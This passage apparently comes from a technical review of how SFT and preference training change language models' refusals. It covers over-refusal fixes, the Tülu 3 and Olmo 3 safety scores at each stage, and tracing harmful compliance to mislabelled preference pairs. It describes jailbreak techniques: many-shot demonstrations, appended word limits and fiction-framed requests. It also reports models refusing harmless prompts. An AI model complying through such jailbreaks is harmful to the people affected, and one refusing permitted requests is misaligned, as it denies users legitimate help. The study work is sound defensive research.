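Safety barely changed in the two larger models. With DCR, Llama gave safe responses to 91% of harmful prompts, compared with 93% after safety SFT alone. On 379 harmless prompts from CoCoNot, DCR lowered Llama's refusals from 6% to 1%. The results on XSTest were also good, but they are weak evidence of how the models handle new prompts because DCR used that test set for training.

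Adding the XSTest prompts to SFT improved OR-Bench results only for the 7B Qwen model. Xue and colleagues saw a much larger improvement from a similar number of examples, perhaps because their examples closely matched the harmful training prompts and weren't mixed with 20,000 ordinary instructions. A larger share of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones might have made SFT more competitive with DCR.

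DCR also lowered Llama's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science test, from 45% to 39%. A judge model preferred the DCR model's answers to those of the SFT-only model 46% of the time. Lu and colleagues expected some loss of knowledge because DCR does not explicitly protect it.

### POROver: reducing over-refusal after SFT

In *POROver*, Karaman, Zabir and colleagues (2024) used DPO to correct a model that SFT had made safe but too cautious. They first studied how the answers used in SFT affect safety and over-refusal. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on 655 harmful prompts from OR-Bench and 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble them. Higher percentages are better in both columns.

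| Training | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Harmless lookalikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on ordinary prompts, GPT-3 answers | 59.9 | 98.3 |
| SFT on ordinary prompts, GPT-4o answers | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| GPT-4o answers, plus 2,000 harmful prompts answered by GPT-3.5 | Similar to 98.6 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o answers, plus 20,000 harmful prompts answered by GPT-4o | 98.6 | 57.6 |
| The 20,000-prompt model after DPO | 97.9 | 82.1 |

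#### What a stronger teacher changes

The first two rows use the same 20,000 prompts, which have nothing to do with safety. Replacing GPT-3's answers with GPT-4o's made the model much safer and slightly more likely to refuse harmless lookalikes. GPT-4o wrote eight answers to each prompt, and a reward model chose the most helpful one. When the answer was chosen at random instead, 86.0% of the trained model's responses were safe and it answered 96.1% of lookalikes, so most of the gain in safety came from switching to GPT-4o. Karaman and colleagues didn't test which features of GPT-4o's answers were responsible.

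Over-refusal was lower when a stronger teacher wrote the training answers to harmful prompts. After training on the 2,000 GPT-3.5 answers from Bianchi and colleagues, the model answered only 11.1% of the harmless prompts that look harmful. After training on GPT-4o's answers, it answered 57.6%, but it needed 20,000 examples to become equally safe. The comparison is hard to interpret because the teacher and the amount of data both changed.

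For a second model, Phi-3-7B, the teacher mattered far more than the number of examples on XSTest. The model answered 70.4% of the harmless prompts after training on 2,000 GPT-3.5 answers, and about 91% after training on 2,000 GPT-4o answers. Using 20,000 GPT-4o answers barely changed that.

GPT-4o's answers to harmful prompts were about three times as long as GPT-3.5's, and some gave partial help. When asked for a senator's home address, GPT-4o declined to give it but listed the senator's public offices. Training on such answers teaches the model to refuse one part of a request and help with another, which may weaken the link between harmless words and refusal. OpenAI later made similar partial help a training goal called "safe completions".

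#### Building the preference pairs

Karaman and colleagues built two kinds of pair for the DPO stage:

- **Harmless lookalikes.** They ran the SFT model on prompts from OR-Bench's 80,000-prompt set, leaving out the test prompts, and kept those it refused. The model's own refusal became the rejected answer. GPT-4o wrote eight alternatives, a judge removed any refusals, and a reward model picked the most helpful of the rest as the chosen answer.
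- **Harmful prompts.** They took GPT-4o's eight answers to each harmful prompt and scored them with Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier. They kept prompts where at least one answer scored close to 0 and another close to 1, then used the safest answer as the chosen one and the least safe as the rejected one.

DPO raised the share of harmless but harmful-looking OR-Bench prompts that Llama answered from 57.6% to 82.1%. Its share of safe responses fell only from 98.6% to 97.9%, which means about 14 unsafe responses instead of 9. Llama's general answer quality didn't change. For Phi-3, the share of OR-Bench prompts answered rose from 54.8% to 85.0%.

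Without the harmful pairs, Llama became much less safe and answered only slightly more lookalikes. Karaman and colleagues suspect that it had learned to comply with everything. The safety gap between the two answers in each harmful pair also mattered. When the team lowered the minimum gap, the model remained safe but still refused many lookalikes.

#### How well the improvement holds up

The OR-Bench result may overstate how well the method works on unfamiliar prompts, because the same automated process produced the lookalike prompts for both training and testing. On the handwritten XSTest prompts, Llama improved only from 89.2% to 90.8%, but it had less room to improve there, so the small gain doesn't show that the method fails on other prompts.

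Karaman and colleagues' results suggest that DPO slightly reduced resistance to jailbreaks, although they conclude that resistance was preserved. They published before-and-after results for four models trained with GPT-4o's answers, using three attacks with 100 prompts each. The attack success rate rose in eight of the twelve comparisons and fell in none. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 8% to 13% for one attack and from 16% to 22% for another. Each increase is small enough to be due to chance, but chance is a less convincing explanation for all eight, since no rate fell.

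The study also lacks a comparison model trained with SFT on the chosen answers instead of DPO. It shows that DPO on these pairs works, but SFT on the helpful answers to the same lookalikes might have produced much of the improvement without the rejected refusals.

### When preference training causes over-refusal

In Cherednichenko and Klypa's experiments, DPO had the opposite effect. Their eight models refused very few harmless prompts after SFT. The team then trained the models on pairs that ranked a safe answer above an unsafe one, using four objectives. The table shows averages over the eight models, in percent.

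| Training | SORRY-Bench ASR | OR-Bench over-refusal | XSTest over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| DPO | 4.1 | 31.7 | 25.3 |
| SafeDPO | 4.3 | 20.6 | 17.7 |
| IPO | 29.9 | 4.0 | 7.1 |
| Suan | 10.1 | 4.0 | 7.4 |

After DPO training, over-refusal rates on OR-Bench ranged from 11.1% for Gemma-2 to 45.4% for Mistral. When asked how to create a harmless virtual virus for teaching, the DPO-trained Mistral model replied that doing so was malicious and illegal.

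SafeDPO adds safety labels to DPO. It reverses any pair that ranks an unsafe answer above a safe one and drops pairs in which both answers are unsafe. It also subtracts a margin $m$ inside the loss when the chosen answer is safe and the rejected one is not:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SafeDPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]-m\big)\Big]$$

The margin makes the loss keep pushing the two answers apart after the push from ordinary DPO would have weakened. Every pair in this experiment already ranked a safe answer first, so the margin was the main change from DPO. Models trained with SafeDPO refused fewer harmless prompts on average than those trained with DPO, but SafeDPO damaged the quality of several models' answers so badly that their safety scores mean little.

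IPO (identity preference optimization) sets a fixed target for the gap between the two answers and penalizes the model for missing it in either direction. This prevented most of the over-refusal, but attacks still succeeded 29.9% of the time, so IPO did much less to make the models safe.

The team's own objective, Suan, differs from DPO in how it weights the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Suan}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}+\tau\Big)+\beta\sum_{y\in\{y_w,y_l\}}\log\cosh\frac{\Delta(y)}{2}\Big]$$

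The first term compares the answers' current probabilities, without reference to the starting model. If the model already strongly prefers the safe answer, the pair has almost no effect, whereas DPO would give it a weight of one half at the first step. The second term penalizes drift from the starting model. Cherednichenko and Klypa argue that Suan reduces over-refusal because it doesn't keep training on pairs the model already gets right.

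The comparison probably favors Suan, because the team chose Suan's settings partly by testing on XSTest and one of the harmful-prompt benchmarks, but used default settings for the other methods. Varying $\beta$ on Llama-3.1 didn't remove DPO's disadvantage, but the learning rate may still have been too high for DPO. The team used the same peak rate for SFT and preference training, whereas Karaman and colleagues cut their rate to an eighth for DPO.

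### The pairs matter more than the objective

DPO reduced over-refusal by 24.5 points in Karaman and colleagues' Llama model and increased it by about 30 points on average in Cherednichenko and Klypa's models. The obvious difference is that Karaman and colleagues included pairs with a harmless prompt and a refusal as the rejected answer, while Cherednichenko and Klypa used only pairs that favored safe answers. The starting points also differed, and a model that refuses only 2% of harmless prompts has little over-refusal for DPO to reduce.

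Better-controlled comparisons also suggest that over-refusal depends on the training data. In the Singlish study, SFT followed by DPO or KTO caused many needless refusals when the preference data covered only harmful prompts. With KTO, adding harmless prompts to that data removed nearly all of these refusals. Xue and colleagues reduced refusals on hard OR-Bench prompts by 41 to 48 points under SFT, prefilled SFT and RL by changing only the harmless data.

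The objective still affects how much over-refusal a one-sided dataset causes. On the same pairs, average over-refusal on OR-Bench ranged from 4.0% to 31.7% depending on the objective. Some of that range reflects a trade-off with safety, as IPO's results show, but Suan did better than expected from a simple trade-off. Its over-refusal was 28 points lower than DPO's, while its attack success was 6 points higher.

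If a model refuses too much, the evidence favors fixing the data first, by adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones while keeping clearly contrasting harmful pairs. A gentler objective may help when such harmless prompts are hard to collect. We don't know whether it would improve on well-balanced pairs alone, because Cherednichenko and Klypa didn't test Suan on a mix like the one in *POROver*.

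## Tülu 3 and Olmo 3: safety scores after each training stage

Developers usually release only the finished model, so outsiders can't measure how each training stage changed its refusals. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, releases the data, code and checkpoints from every post-training stage of its Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 models, along with safety scores for each stage. Anyone can run new tests on the intermediate checkpoints, or repeat a stage with some of the data removed.

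*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) started from Meta's 8B, 70B and 405B Llama 3.1 base models. It used SFT, then DPO, then RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and the model earns a reward only if the answer is correct. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) used the same three stages on base models that Ai2 had pretrained. It produced a line of Think models, which write out their reasoning before answering, and a line of Instruct models, which answer directly.

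### What the safety data in SFT contributed

Both recipes took their safety prompts from the same three datasets: CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. CoCoNot contains requests that a model shouldn't simply comply with, some of which are incomplete or impossible rather than harmful. It also includes harmless prompts for contrast. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak both contain harmful and harmless prompts, some of them written in the style of jailbreaks. The table shows how many prompts each stage used.

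| Stage | CoCoNot | WildGuardMix | WildJailbreak | Share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 SFT | 10,983 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 11.8% |
| Tülu 3 DPO (at most) | 10,983 | 26,356 | 26,356 | Varies by model size |
| Olmo 3 32B Think SFT | 9,549 | 36,673 | 40,002 | 3.8% |
| Olmo 3 Think DPO | 927 | 5,338 | 5,616 | 5.9% |

Neither recipe had a safety category in its RL data. Tülu 3 used about 30,000 math and instruction-following prompts for its two smaller models and only math prompts for the 405B model. Olmo 3 used math, instruction-following, coding and general chat prompts. Some of the chat prompts came from real conversations and from Tülu 3's SFT data, so they may have included a few harmful requests.

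To measure the safety data's effect, Lambert and colleagues repeated SFT on the 8B model without it. The model's safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while none of its eleven other scores changed by more than two points. Grade-school math, for example, went from 76.2 to 76.9. The team calls the safety data "orthogonal" to the rest, meaning that it affects safety and little else. This is the clearest evidence in either recipe of what safety data does, because the base model, the objective and the other data stayed the same.

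Even without the safety data, the model scored about as well as Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, at 75.2. Some of this safety may come from GPT-4o, which wrote many of the remaining answers. *POROver* found that training on GPT-4o's answers to ordinary prompts made a model much safer. But not all the general data helped, because the safety score rose to 95.2 when the Tülu team removed 100,000 real conversations between users and GPT-4.

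Ettinger and colleagues ran the opposite test for Olmo 3, adding safety data to a small SFT mix of only reasoning problems. The model's math score barely changed and one coding score fell from 35.4 to 31.7, but its general chat score rose from 19.0 to 33.0. The original mix had little ordinary conversation, so almost any chat data might have had this effect.

### Why Tülu 3's safety score fell after DPO

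Tülu 3's safety score is the unweighted average of six tests. Four of them measure only how often a model refuses harmful requests. The other two, XSTest and WildJailbreak's test set, also include harmless prompts that the model should answer. The WildGuard classifier labels each response as a refusal or not. Higher scores are better throughout the table.

| Test | 8B SFT | 8B DPO | 8B RL | 70B SFT | 70B DPO | 70B RL |
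|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 | 98.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| WildGuardTest | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 95.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 | 95.3 | 87.0 | 86.7 |
| Do-Anything-Now | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 | 93.7 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
| WildJailbreak | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 | 88.6 | 86.3 | 86.2 |
| XSTest | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 | 91.1 | 94.9 | 92.4 |
| **Average** | **93.1** | **87.2** | **85.5** | **94.4** | **89.0** | **88.3** |

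The 405B model started lower and changed less, going from 87.7 after SFT to 85.5 after DPO and 86.7 after RL.

Most of the fall after DPO came from Do-Anything-Now, a test of 300 prompts that combine HarmBench requests with well-known jailbreak templates. It accounts for more than half of the fall in the 8B model's average and about three quarters of the fall in the 70B model's. Refusal rates for plain harmful requests fell much less, though the change varied by category. Between SFT and the end of training, the 8B model's refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 100% to 79.6% for misinformation requests but rose from 96.2% to 100% for requests about illegal activities.

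#### The improvement on XSTest

After DPO, the 8B model handled about 9 more of XSTest's 450 prompts correctly, and the 70B model handled about 17 more. Both models refused less on most of the other tests, so they probably improved on XSTest by answering harmless prompts they had previously refused.

The average gives very little weight to reductions in over-refusal. A model that refused every prompt would score 100 on four of the tests and 44 on XSTest. Its average would be between about 82 and 89, depending on how the team weighted the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak. The real models scored 87.2 and 89.0 after DPO, so a model that refuses everything could score about as well. A lower average can therefore hide a real reduction in over-refusal. But the loss of resistance to jailbreaks was also real, and much larger than the gain on XSTest.

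The scores after SFT may also overstate how safe the models are on unfamiliar prompts. The training prompts came from the same sources as two of the tests, although Lambert and colleagues removed close matches. They kept a separate set of unseen tests to check whether they had tuned the recipe too closely to the main ones, but that set had no safety test.

#### How the preference data could weaken refusals

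For each prompt, the team collected four answers from a pool of models that included its own SFT models. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The team used the answer with the highest average rating as the chosen answer and a random lower-rated one as the rejected answer.

None of these ratings measures whether an answer is safe. If one model refused a harmful request and another gave a truthful, detailed answer, the harmful answer could easily get the higher rating. The pair would then train the model to comply, even though the prompt came from a safety dataset. Pairs of two refusals could also have made the model less likely to refuse, as they did in Razin and colleagues' experiments. Researchers have since tried to identify the individual pairs that make a model stop refusing.

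The team accepted the drop in safety partly because it chose the preference data mix with the best average over all its tests, and safety was only one of twelve scores. DPO lowered the 8B model's safety score by 5.9 points but raised its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, by 21.1 points. The model's overall average rose from 60.6 to 64.7.

RL affected safety much less than DPO did, changing the average safety score by −1.7 points at 8B, −0.7 at 70B and +1.2 at 405B. The 70B model stayed very close to its DPO checkpoint, with a KL divergence well below 1 throughout. These small changes may be due to chance variation between training runs. When the team repeated SFT on the 70B model with three random seeds, the overall average ranged from 70.0 to 72.6.

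### Olmo 3: the Instruct and Think models

DPO lowered the safety score of Olmo's 32B Instruct model but slightly raised the scores of the Think models. In the table, the Instruct scores are from Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct-SFT*, the Olmo 3 32B Think scores are from Ai2's card for that model, and the other scores are from Ettinger and colleagues.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
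|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think (longer RL) | 64.8 | 65.3 | 83.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |

These numbers aren't comparable with Tülu 3's, because the Olmo team revised its set of tests and sampled answers with some randomness, whereas the Tülu team always took the model's most probable next token in its safety tests. The two Olmo lines seem comparable with each other, because four other models, including Gemma 3 27B, appear in both sets of results and their safety scores differ by no more than half a point between the two.

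#### Why the Think models scored lower

After SFT, the 32B Think model scored 27.3 points lower than the Instruct model. Reasoning probably explains part of the gap. Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, which can run with or without reasoning, scored 69.0 with it and 81.6 without it. A model that reasons before answering has more opportunity to generate a justification for complying, as Nguyen and colleagues' Llama model did when it classified a request for coded political posts as safe.

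The source of the training answers may matter too. The Think SFT data reused Tülu 3's safety prompts, but the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 wrote new reasoning and answers for them. A 32B Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output scored 63.6 for safety, close to Olmo's 64.8. The gap was wider at 7B, where the Qwen model scored 54.0 and Olmo scored 65.8.

A shortage of safety examples is a less convincing explanation. Safety prompts made up a much smaller share of the Think SFT data than of Tülu 3's, but the Think data still had more than 86,000. Bianchi and colleagues made LLaMA 7B much safer with no more than 1,000 safety examples, though they mixed them into a far smaller dataset.

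#### Why DPO affected the 32B models differently

For the Think models, Ettinger and colleagues built preference pairs by taking every chosen answer from Qwen 3 32B and every rejected one from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B, without using a judge. They assumed that the larger model would generally reason better, which is sensible for math. On a harmful prompt, however, both models might refuse or both might comply, and nothing guarantees that the chosen answer is safer. Qwen 3 32B's safety score was also only about four points above that of the Think model trained on its answers. It isn't surprising, then, that DPO raised the safety score by just 0.5 points at 32B and 1.9 at 7B.

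The Instruct preference data used the same approach but added multi-turn conversations, pairs that encouraged shorter answers, and pairs rated by a judge model. The judge ratings could have weakened refusals in the same way as in Tülu 3. The starting point may also have mattered, because the 32B Instruct model already scored 92.1 after SFT, and a model that refuses nearly every harmful request has much more room to get worse than to improve.

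#### The effect of longer RL

The largest change in the Think line's safety scores came from RL, even though it used no dedicated safety data. Olmo 3 32B Think trained for 750 steps of RL. For version 3.1, the team continued the same run to 2,300 steps, and the safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. Only the score on a test of following precise instructions improved more. Ettinger and colleagues nevertheless describe scores on most benchmarks outside math, reasoning and instruction following as largely unchanged.

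The RL method did not penalize the model for moving away from its starting point, so a long run could produce such a large shift in behavior. This doesn't explain why the model became safer. The score also doesn't show whether the model refused more harmful requests, fewer harmless ones, or both.

### Separating the data from the objective

Scores after each stage show when refusals changed, but not whether SFT or DPO is better at teaching them. When the Tülu team moved from SFT to DPO, it changed the objective, the answers, the mix of prompts and the learning rate at once. Any of these changes could have caused the drop in safety, though the evidence about the judge's ratings suggests it was the answers. If the team had continued SFT on the chosen answers, the model might have lost just as many refusals.

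Ettinger and colleagues ran that kind of comparison for reasoning. They started with a 7B Think model that had been through SFT and trained one copy with more SFT on answers from Qwen 3 32B. They trained another copy with DPO, using the same answers as the preferred ones and weaker answers from Qwen 3 0.6B as the rejected ones. The average score over ten benchmarks was 70.3 at the start, 64.5 after more SFT and 72.9 after DPO.

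The chosen answers were evidently worse than those the model had already learned from, so imitating them made the model worse. With DPO, the model could still learn from the difference between the chosen and rejected answers. This is strong evidence that a model can learn something from data with a preference objective that it can't learn with SFT, but none of the ten benchmarks measured safety. A similar test on refusals would need pairs that differ clearly in safety, not just in reasoning ability.

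The scores also can't show what would happen if the stages came in a different order. Testing that requires training several branches from the same checkpoint, as researchers have since done with OLMo-2-1B, a smaller Ai2 model.

### Harmless examples that weaken refusals after SFT

Ai2 released the Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct checkpoints, so other researchers could look for changes that the model's safety score might miss. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) tested the checkpoints with a variation on many-shot jailbreaking. To the usual examples of an assistant answering harmful requests, they added examples of it answering harmless ones, such as ordinary chat questions, to test whether the harmless examples also made the model more willing to comply.

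They presented the examples as earlier turns in a conversation, with the harmless ones first and the harmful ones last, followed by a harmful request drawn from a pool of 1,404. They fixed the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and varied the number of harmless ones. The order matters because harmful examples have more influence when they are close to the final request, and adding harmless ones before them didn't move them further away.

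Dai and Patel then fitted a logistic regression to the results:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{comply})}{1-P(\text{comply})}=\beta_0+\beta_1\log(N_h+1)+\beta_2\log(N_b+1)$$

Here $N_h$ is the number of harmful examples and $N_b$ the number of harmless ones. If $\beta_2$ is positive, harmless examples make the model more likely to comply with the harmful request. If it is zero, they have no effect.

At the SFT checkpoint, $\beta_2$ was 0.092, a result far too strong to be due to chance. With that value, adding 30 harmless examples raises the odds of a harmful answer by a little over a third. After DPO, $\beta_2$ was −0.011, not statistically distinguishable from zero, and it was almost the same after RL. Each fit pooled about 42,000 responses, but many were to the same requests, so the test somewhat understates the uncertainty. This probably doesn't matter, because the SFT and DPO checkpoints differ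 so much.

Examples of ordinary helpfulness seem to have made the SFT model willing to help with anything, and DPO removed that weakness. Yet Olmo's safety score fell by 3.2 points in the same stage. Someone who looked only at the score would conclude that DPO made the model slightly less safe, and would miss its improvement on this kind of prompt.

Dai and Patel call preference optimization the critical stage for this change, but they compared training stages in only one model, and its DPO stage used new data as well as a new objective. They also tested the finished versions of three other models. Harmless examples made Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B less likely to comply with harmful requests, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B very slightly more likely. Without checkpoints from those models' earlier stages, we can't tell whether preference training caused any of these differences.

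## Tracing lost refusals to individual preference pairs

GPT-4o's ratings may have led Tülu 3's preference data to favor some harmful answers over refusals. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, have since found many such pairs in Ai2's open preference datasets. Retraining models without these pairs removed much of the harmful compliance that DPO had added.

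### Harmful requests with a word limit

The first study, Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), reports that DPO made OLMo 2 7B, an earlier Ai2 model, comply with some harmful requests when they came with a formatting instruction. One example asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor. The SFT and DPO checkpoints both refused this every time. With "(no more than 50 words)" added, the SFT checkpoint still always refused, but the DPO checkpoint complied 95% of the time.

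Xiao and Aranguri looked for the responsible pairs in four steps:

1. They had another model write 8,000 harmful requests. They kept the 150 that got a harmful answer only from the DPO checkpoint, and only with a formatting instruction.
2. They ran both checkpoints' answers to these requests through the SFT model and averaged the activations over each answer. Subtracting the average for the SFT checkpoint's refusal from the average for the DPO checkpoint's harmful answer gave a direction for each request. The mean of the 150 directions is the probe.
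3. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, they subtracted the average activation for the rejected answer from that for the chosen one.
4. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the probe.

The pairs at the top of the ranking had harmful or sexually explicit prompts, often with detailed instructions about tone and format. The chosen answer complied and the rejected one refused.

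A high rank doesn't prove that a pair caused the behavior, so Xiao and Aranguri edited the data and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. They tested the new models on 120 harmful requests with formatting instructions, taken from real conversations. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs cut harmful answers by 63%. Keeping those pairs but swapping their chosen and rejected labels cut harmful answers by 78%.

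The swap is more informative than the removal because it changed only the labels and kept every prompt and answer. The labels must therefore have caused much of the problem. Swapping slightly lowered the model's score on grade-school math, but removal did not. Both changes slightly increased over-refusal.

Twenty models had written the answers in the dataset, and dropping every pair that included an answer from any of the four worst cut harmful answers by 84%. This change was much less selective, and would have removed more than a third of the data if all 20 models had contributed equally. The 84% reduction was also the best of several results, since each way of ranking the models picked out a different four.

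Running the probe on the whole dataset cost about $30. Scoring the answers for toxicity with a judge model cost $500, and a gradient-based method cost about $320. Both alternatives did better than the probe when the researchers removed only a few pairs, but worse when they removed 30,000.

### Whether the pairs were mislabelled

Xiao and Aranguri suggest that the dataset contains systematically mislabelled pairs. GPT-4o graded the answers, as it did for Tülu 3. A grader that rewards following instructions may score a 50-word message above a refusal, which could explain why formatting instructions had such a large effect.

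Some of the labels are debatable rather than plainly wrong. Developers could reasonably disagree about one of the five highest-ranked pairs, which favored a poem mocking a public figure's appearance over a refusal to write it. Another pair, near the bottom of the ranking, favored a refusal to write a sarcastic critique of a children's TV show. The model therefore learned from inconsistent judgments about what to refuse.

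Human raters wouldn't necessarily have done better. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared three datasets of human preferences, using a scale on which negative values mean that people tended to reject answers with a given trait. Refusing to answer scored −0.75 in general arena data, where users vote between two models' answers, −0.33 in PRISM, and 0.18 in MultiPref, whose raters slightly favored refusals.

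For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues at Meta left out every safety comparison in which the chosen answer was unsafe and the other was safe, a rule that would have excluded the clearest cases. They believed people would prefer safer answers anyway, but the arena voters tended to choose the answer with more harmful information.

### Predicting what DPO will change

The OLMo 2 probe works only after DPO has finished, because it needs examples of the new behavior. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how behavior would change from the preference data and the SFT checkpoint alone. They mainly used Dolci, the dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train the Olmo 3 Instruct models, and trained Llama-3.1-8B and two Olmo models on it.

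Their method relies on a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a list of about 65,000. Many of these features become active for a recognizable subject or style, such as religious scripture or the standard wording of a refusal. The prediction then takes five steps:

1. Run every pair through the SFT model and record how often each feature is active in the chosen answer and in the rejected one.
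2. Group features that tend to be active together. This produced 814 groups.
3. Sort the pairs into 512 topics according to the features that appear in either answer, ignoring which answer was chosen. Pairs about violence can then share a topic whether the refusal was chosen or rejected.
4. For each pair $i$ and feature group $T_m$, calculate how much more the group appears in the chosen answer:

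$$u_{i,m}=\frac{1}{|T_m|}\sum_{g\in T_m}\Big(\mathbf{1}\{c_{i,g}>0.01\}-\mathbf{1}\{r_{i,g}>0.01\}\Big)$$

5. Compare the average of $u$ within each topic with its average over the other pairs, and keep only differences that have the same sign in both halves of the data.

Here $c_{i,g}$ and $r_{i,g}$ are the shares of tokens in the chosen and rejected answers on which feature $g$ is active, and each bracketed condition counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. Suppose that in a group of ten refusal features, seven pass the 1% threshold only in the rejected answer and one passes it only in the chosen answer. Then $u=(1-7)/10=-0.6$. If most pairs on a topic look like this, the method predicts that DPO will make refusals on that topic rarer.

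The comparison with other topics in the last step corrects for general differences between chosen and rejected answers. For example, chosen answers may be longer, so more features could pass the threshold.

A second version of the method starts from features of the prompt instead, so it can separate pairs that reward refusing harmful requests from pairs that reward refusing harmless requests for advice. Counting refusals among the chosen answers would not distinguish the two.

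#### How well the predictions matched

To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues sampled answers from the Llama model before and after DPO and measured how much each feature group had changed. Predictions based on answers accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes ($R^2=0.9$), while those based on prompts accounted for 58%. Many of the prompt groups covered only about 0.1% of the data, which is often too little to change the model noticeably.

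The 90% figure shows only that the method can predict shifts in the model's features on familiar kinds of prompt, because the test prompts came from Dolci itself and the same autoencoder supplied both the predictions and the measurements. It doesn't mean that the method predicts 90% of changes in behavior. But one of the method's main predictions, that the model would comply with more harmful requests, also held on separate safety benchmarks.

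The pairs behind this prediction often used fiction to justify a harmful request. Goodfire's own summary of the work, *Predictive Data Debugging*, gives the example of a prompt set in a fictional world without ethics, where a rogue AI has to find a drug dealer. The chosen answer played along, and the rejected one refused. The SFT checkpoint had refused a request about illegally modifying a gun, presented as research for a thriller, but after DPO the model tried to help with it.

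Ai2 (2026), which built Dolci, says that Goodfire traced part of the loss of safety to pairs like these.

### Repairing the data or the training signal

Bhalla and colleagues tested several repairs on four models. They trained three on Dolci and the fourth, a 70B model, on Tülu 3's preference data. They computed a refusal direction for each SFT checkpoint and scored every answer by how strongly its activations pointed in that direction. They then used the scores in two main ways.

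Filtering removed the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer's refusal score exceeded the chosen answer's by the largest margin. For Dolci, that was about 13,000 pairs.

**Reward shaping** kept all the pairs but added a term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]+\lambda\,[\tilde s(y_w)-\tilde s(y_l)]\Big)$$

The standardized refusal score is $\tilde s$, and $\lambda$ is negative. If $\lambda=-2$ and the rejected answer scores two units higher than the chosen one because it refuses, the new term adds 4 inside the brackets. The pair's weight at the first training step then falls from 0.5 to about 0.02, so the model learns almost nothing from it. If the chosen answer is the one that refuses and scores two units higher, the weight rises to about 0.98. Reward shaping can therefore strengthen refusals, while filtering can only remove pairs that weaken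 them.

The table shows each model's average rate of harmful answers across several benchmarks, many of which use jailbreaks. It also shows the share of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless prompts that each model answered, and each model's average accuracy on 17 tests of math, science and reasoning. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Training | Harmful answers | Harmless prompts answered | Accuracy |
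|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 15.7 | 88.8 | 40.4 |
| | DPO | 21.7 | 98.8 | 43.4 |
| | DPO, filtered | 15.6 | 96.0 | 42.9 |
| | DPO, reward shaping | 4.0 | 84.4 | 42.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | SFT | 12.0 | 89.6 | 54.1 |
| | DPO | 13.2 | 98.0 | 62.9 |
| | DPO, filtered | 5.8 | 93.2 | 63.3 |
| | DPO, reward shaping | 1.4 | 80.4 | 64.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | SFT | 9.0 | 90.0 | 58.8 |
| | DPO | 14.3 | 100.0 | 69.8 |
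| | DPO, filtered | 5.1 | 97.6 | 68.8 |
| | DPO, reward shaping | 3.4 | 96.4 | 68.9 |
| Tülu 3 70B | SFT | 7.4 | 88.4 | 50.7 |
| | DPO | 19.7 | 97.6 | 62.3 |
| | DPO, filtered | 5.0 | 94.0 | 62.2 |
| | DPO, reward shaping | 0.3 | 85.6 | 63.1 |

Ordinary DPO made every model more accurate and more willing to answer both harmful and harmless prompts. Filtering out 5% of the preference pairs kept nearly all of the accuracy and most of the improvement on harmless prompts, while reducing harmful answers to the SFT level or lower. DPO's benefits therefore didn't require the loss of safety.

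Bhalla and colleagues favor reward shaping, which produced the fewest harmful answers. But it left three of the four models answering fewer harmless prompts than they had after SFT. Filtering looks like the better choice for those three if the developer also wants to limit over-refusal. Since $\lambda$ controls how far the model shifts toward refusing, a smaller value might give a better balance.

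These figures probably overstate somewhat how well the repairs work, because the table gives the best setting for each method and the team tried several on the two smaller models. The measured damage from DPO also depends on the tests. The 32B Olmo model fell by 8.9 points on this team's combined safety score, compared with 3.2 points in Ai2's own results. The team reran the DPO training and used a different set of benchmarks.

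A third repair, steering during training, was less reliable. The team shifted the activations away from refusal on pairs whose chosen answer refused, so that the model would have to learn a stronger refusal to compensate. On the 70B model, this lowered the rate of harmful answers from 19.7% to only 17.9%. Steering on rejected answers instead lowered the rate to 8.8%. The team also tried adding prompts during training that explained away the unwanted behavior, but dropped this because it gave no consistent improvement.

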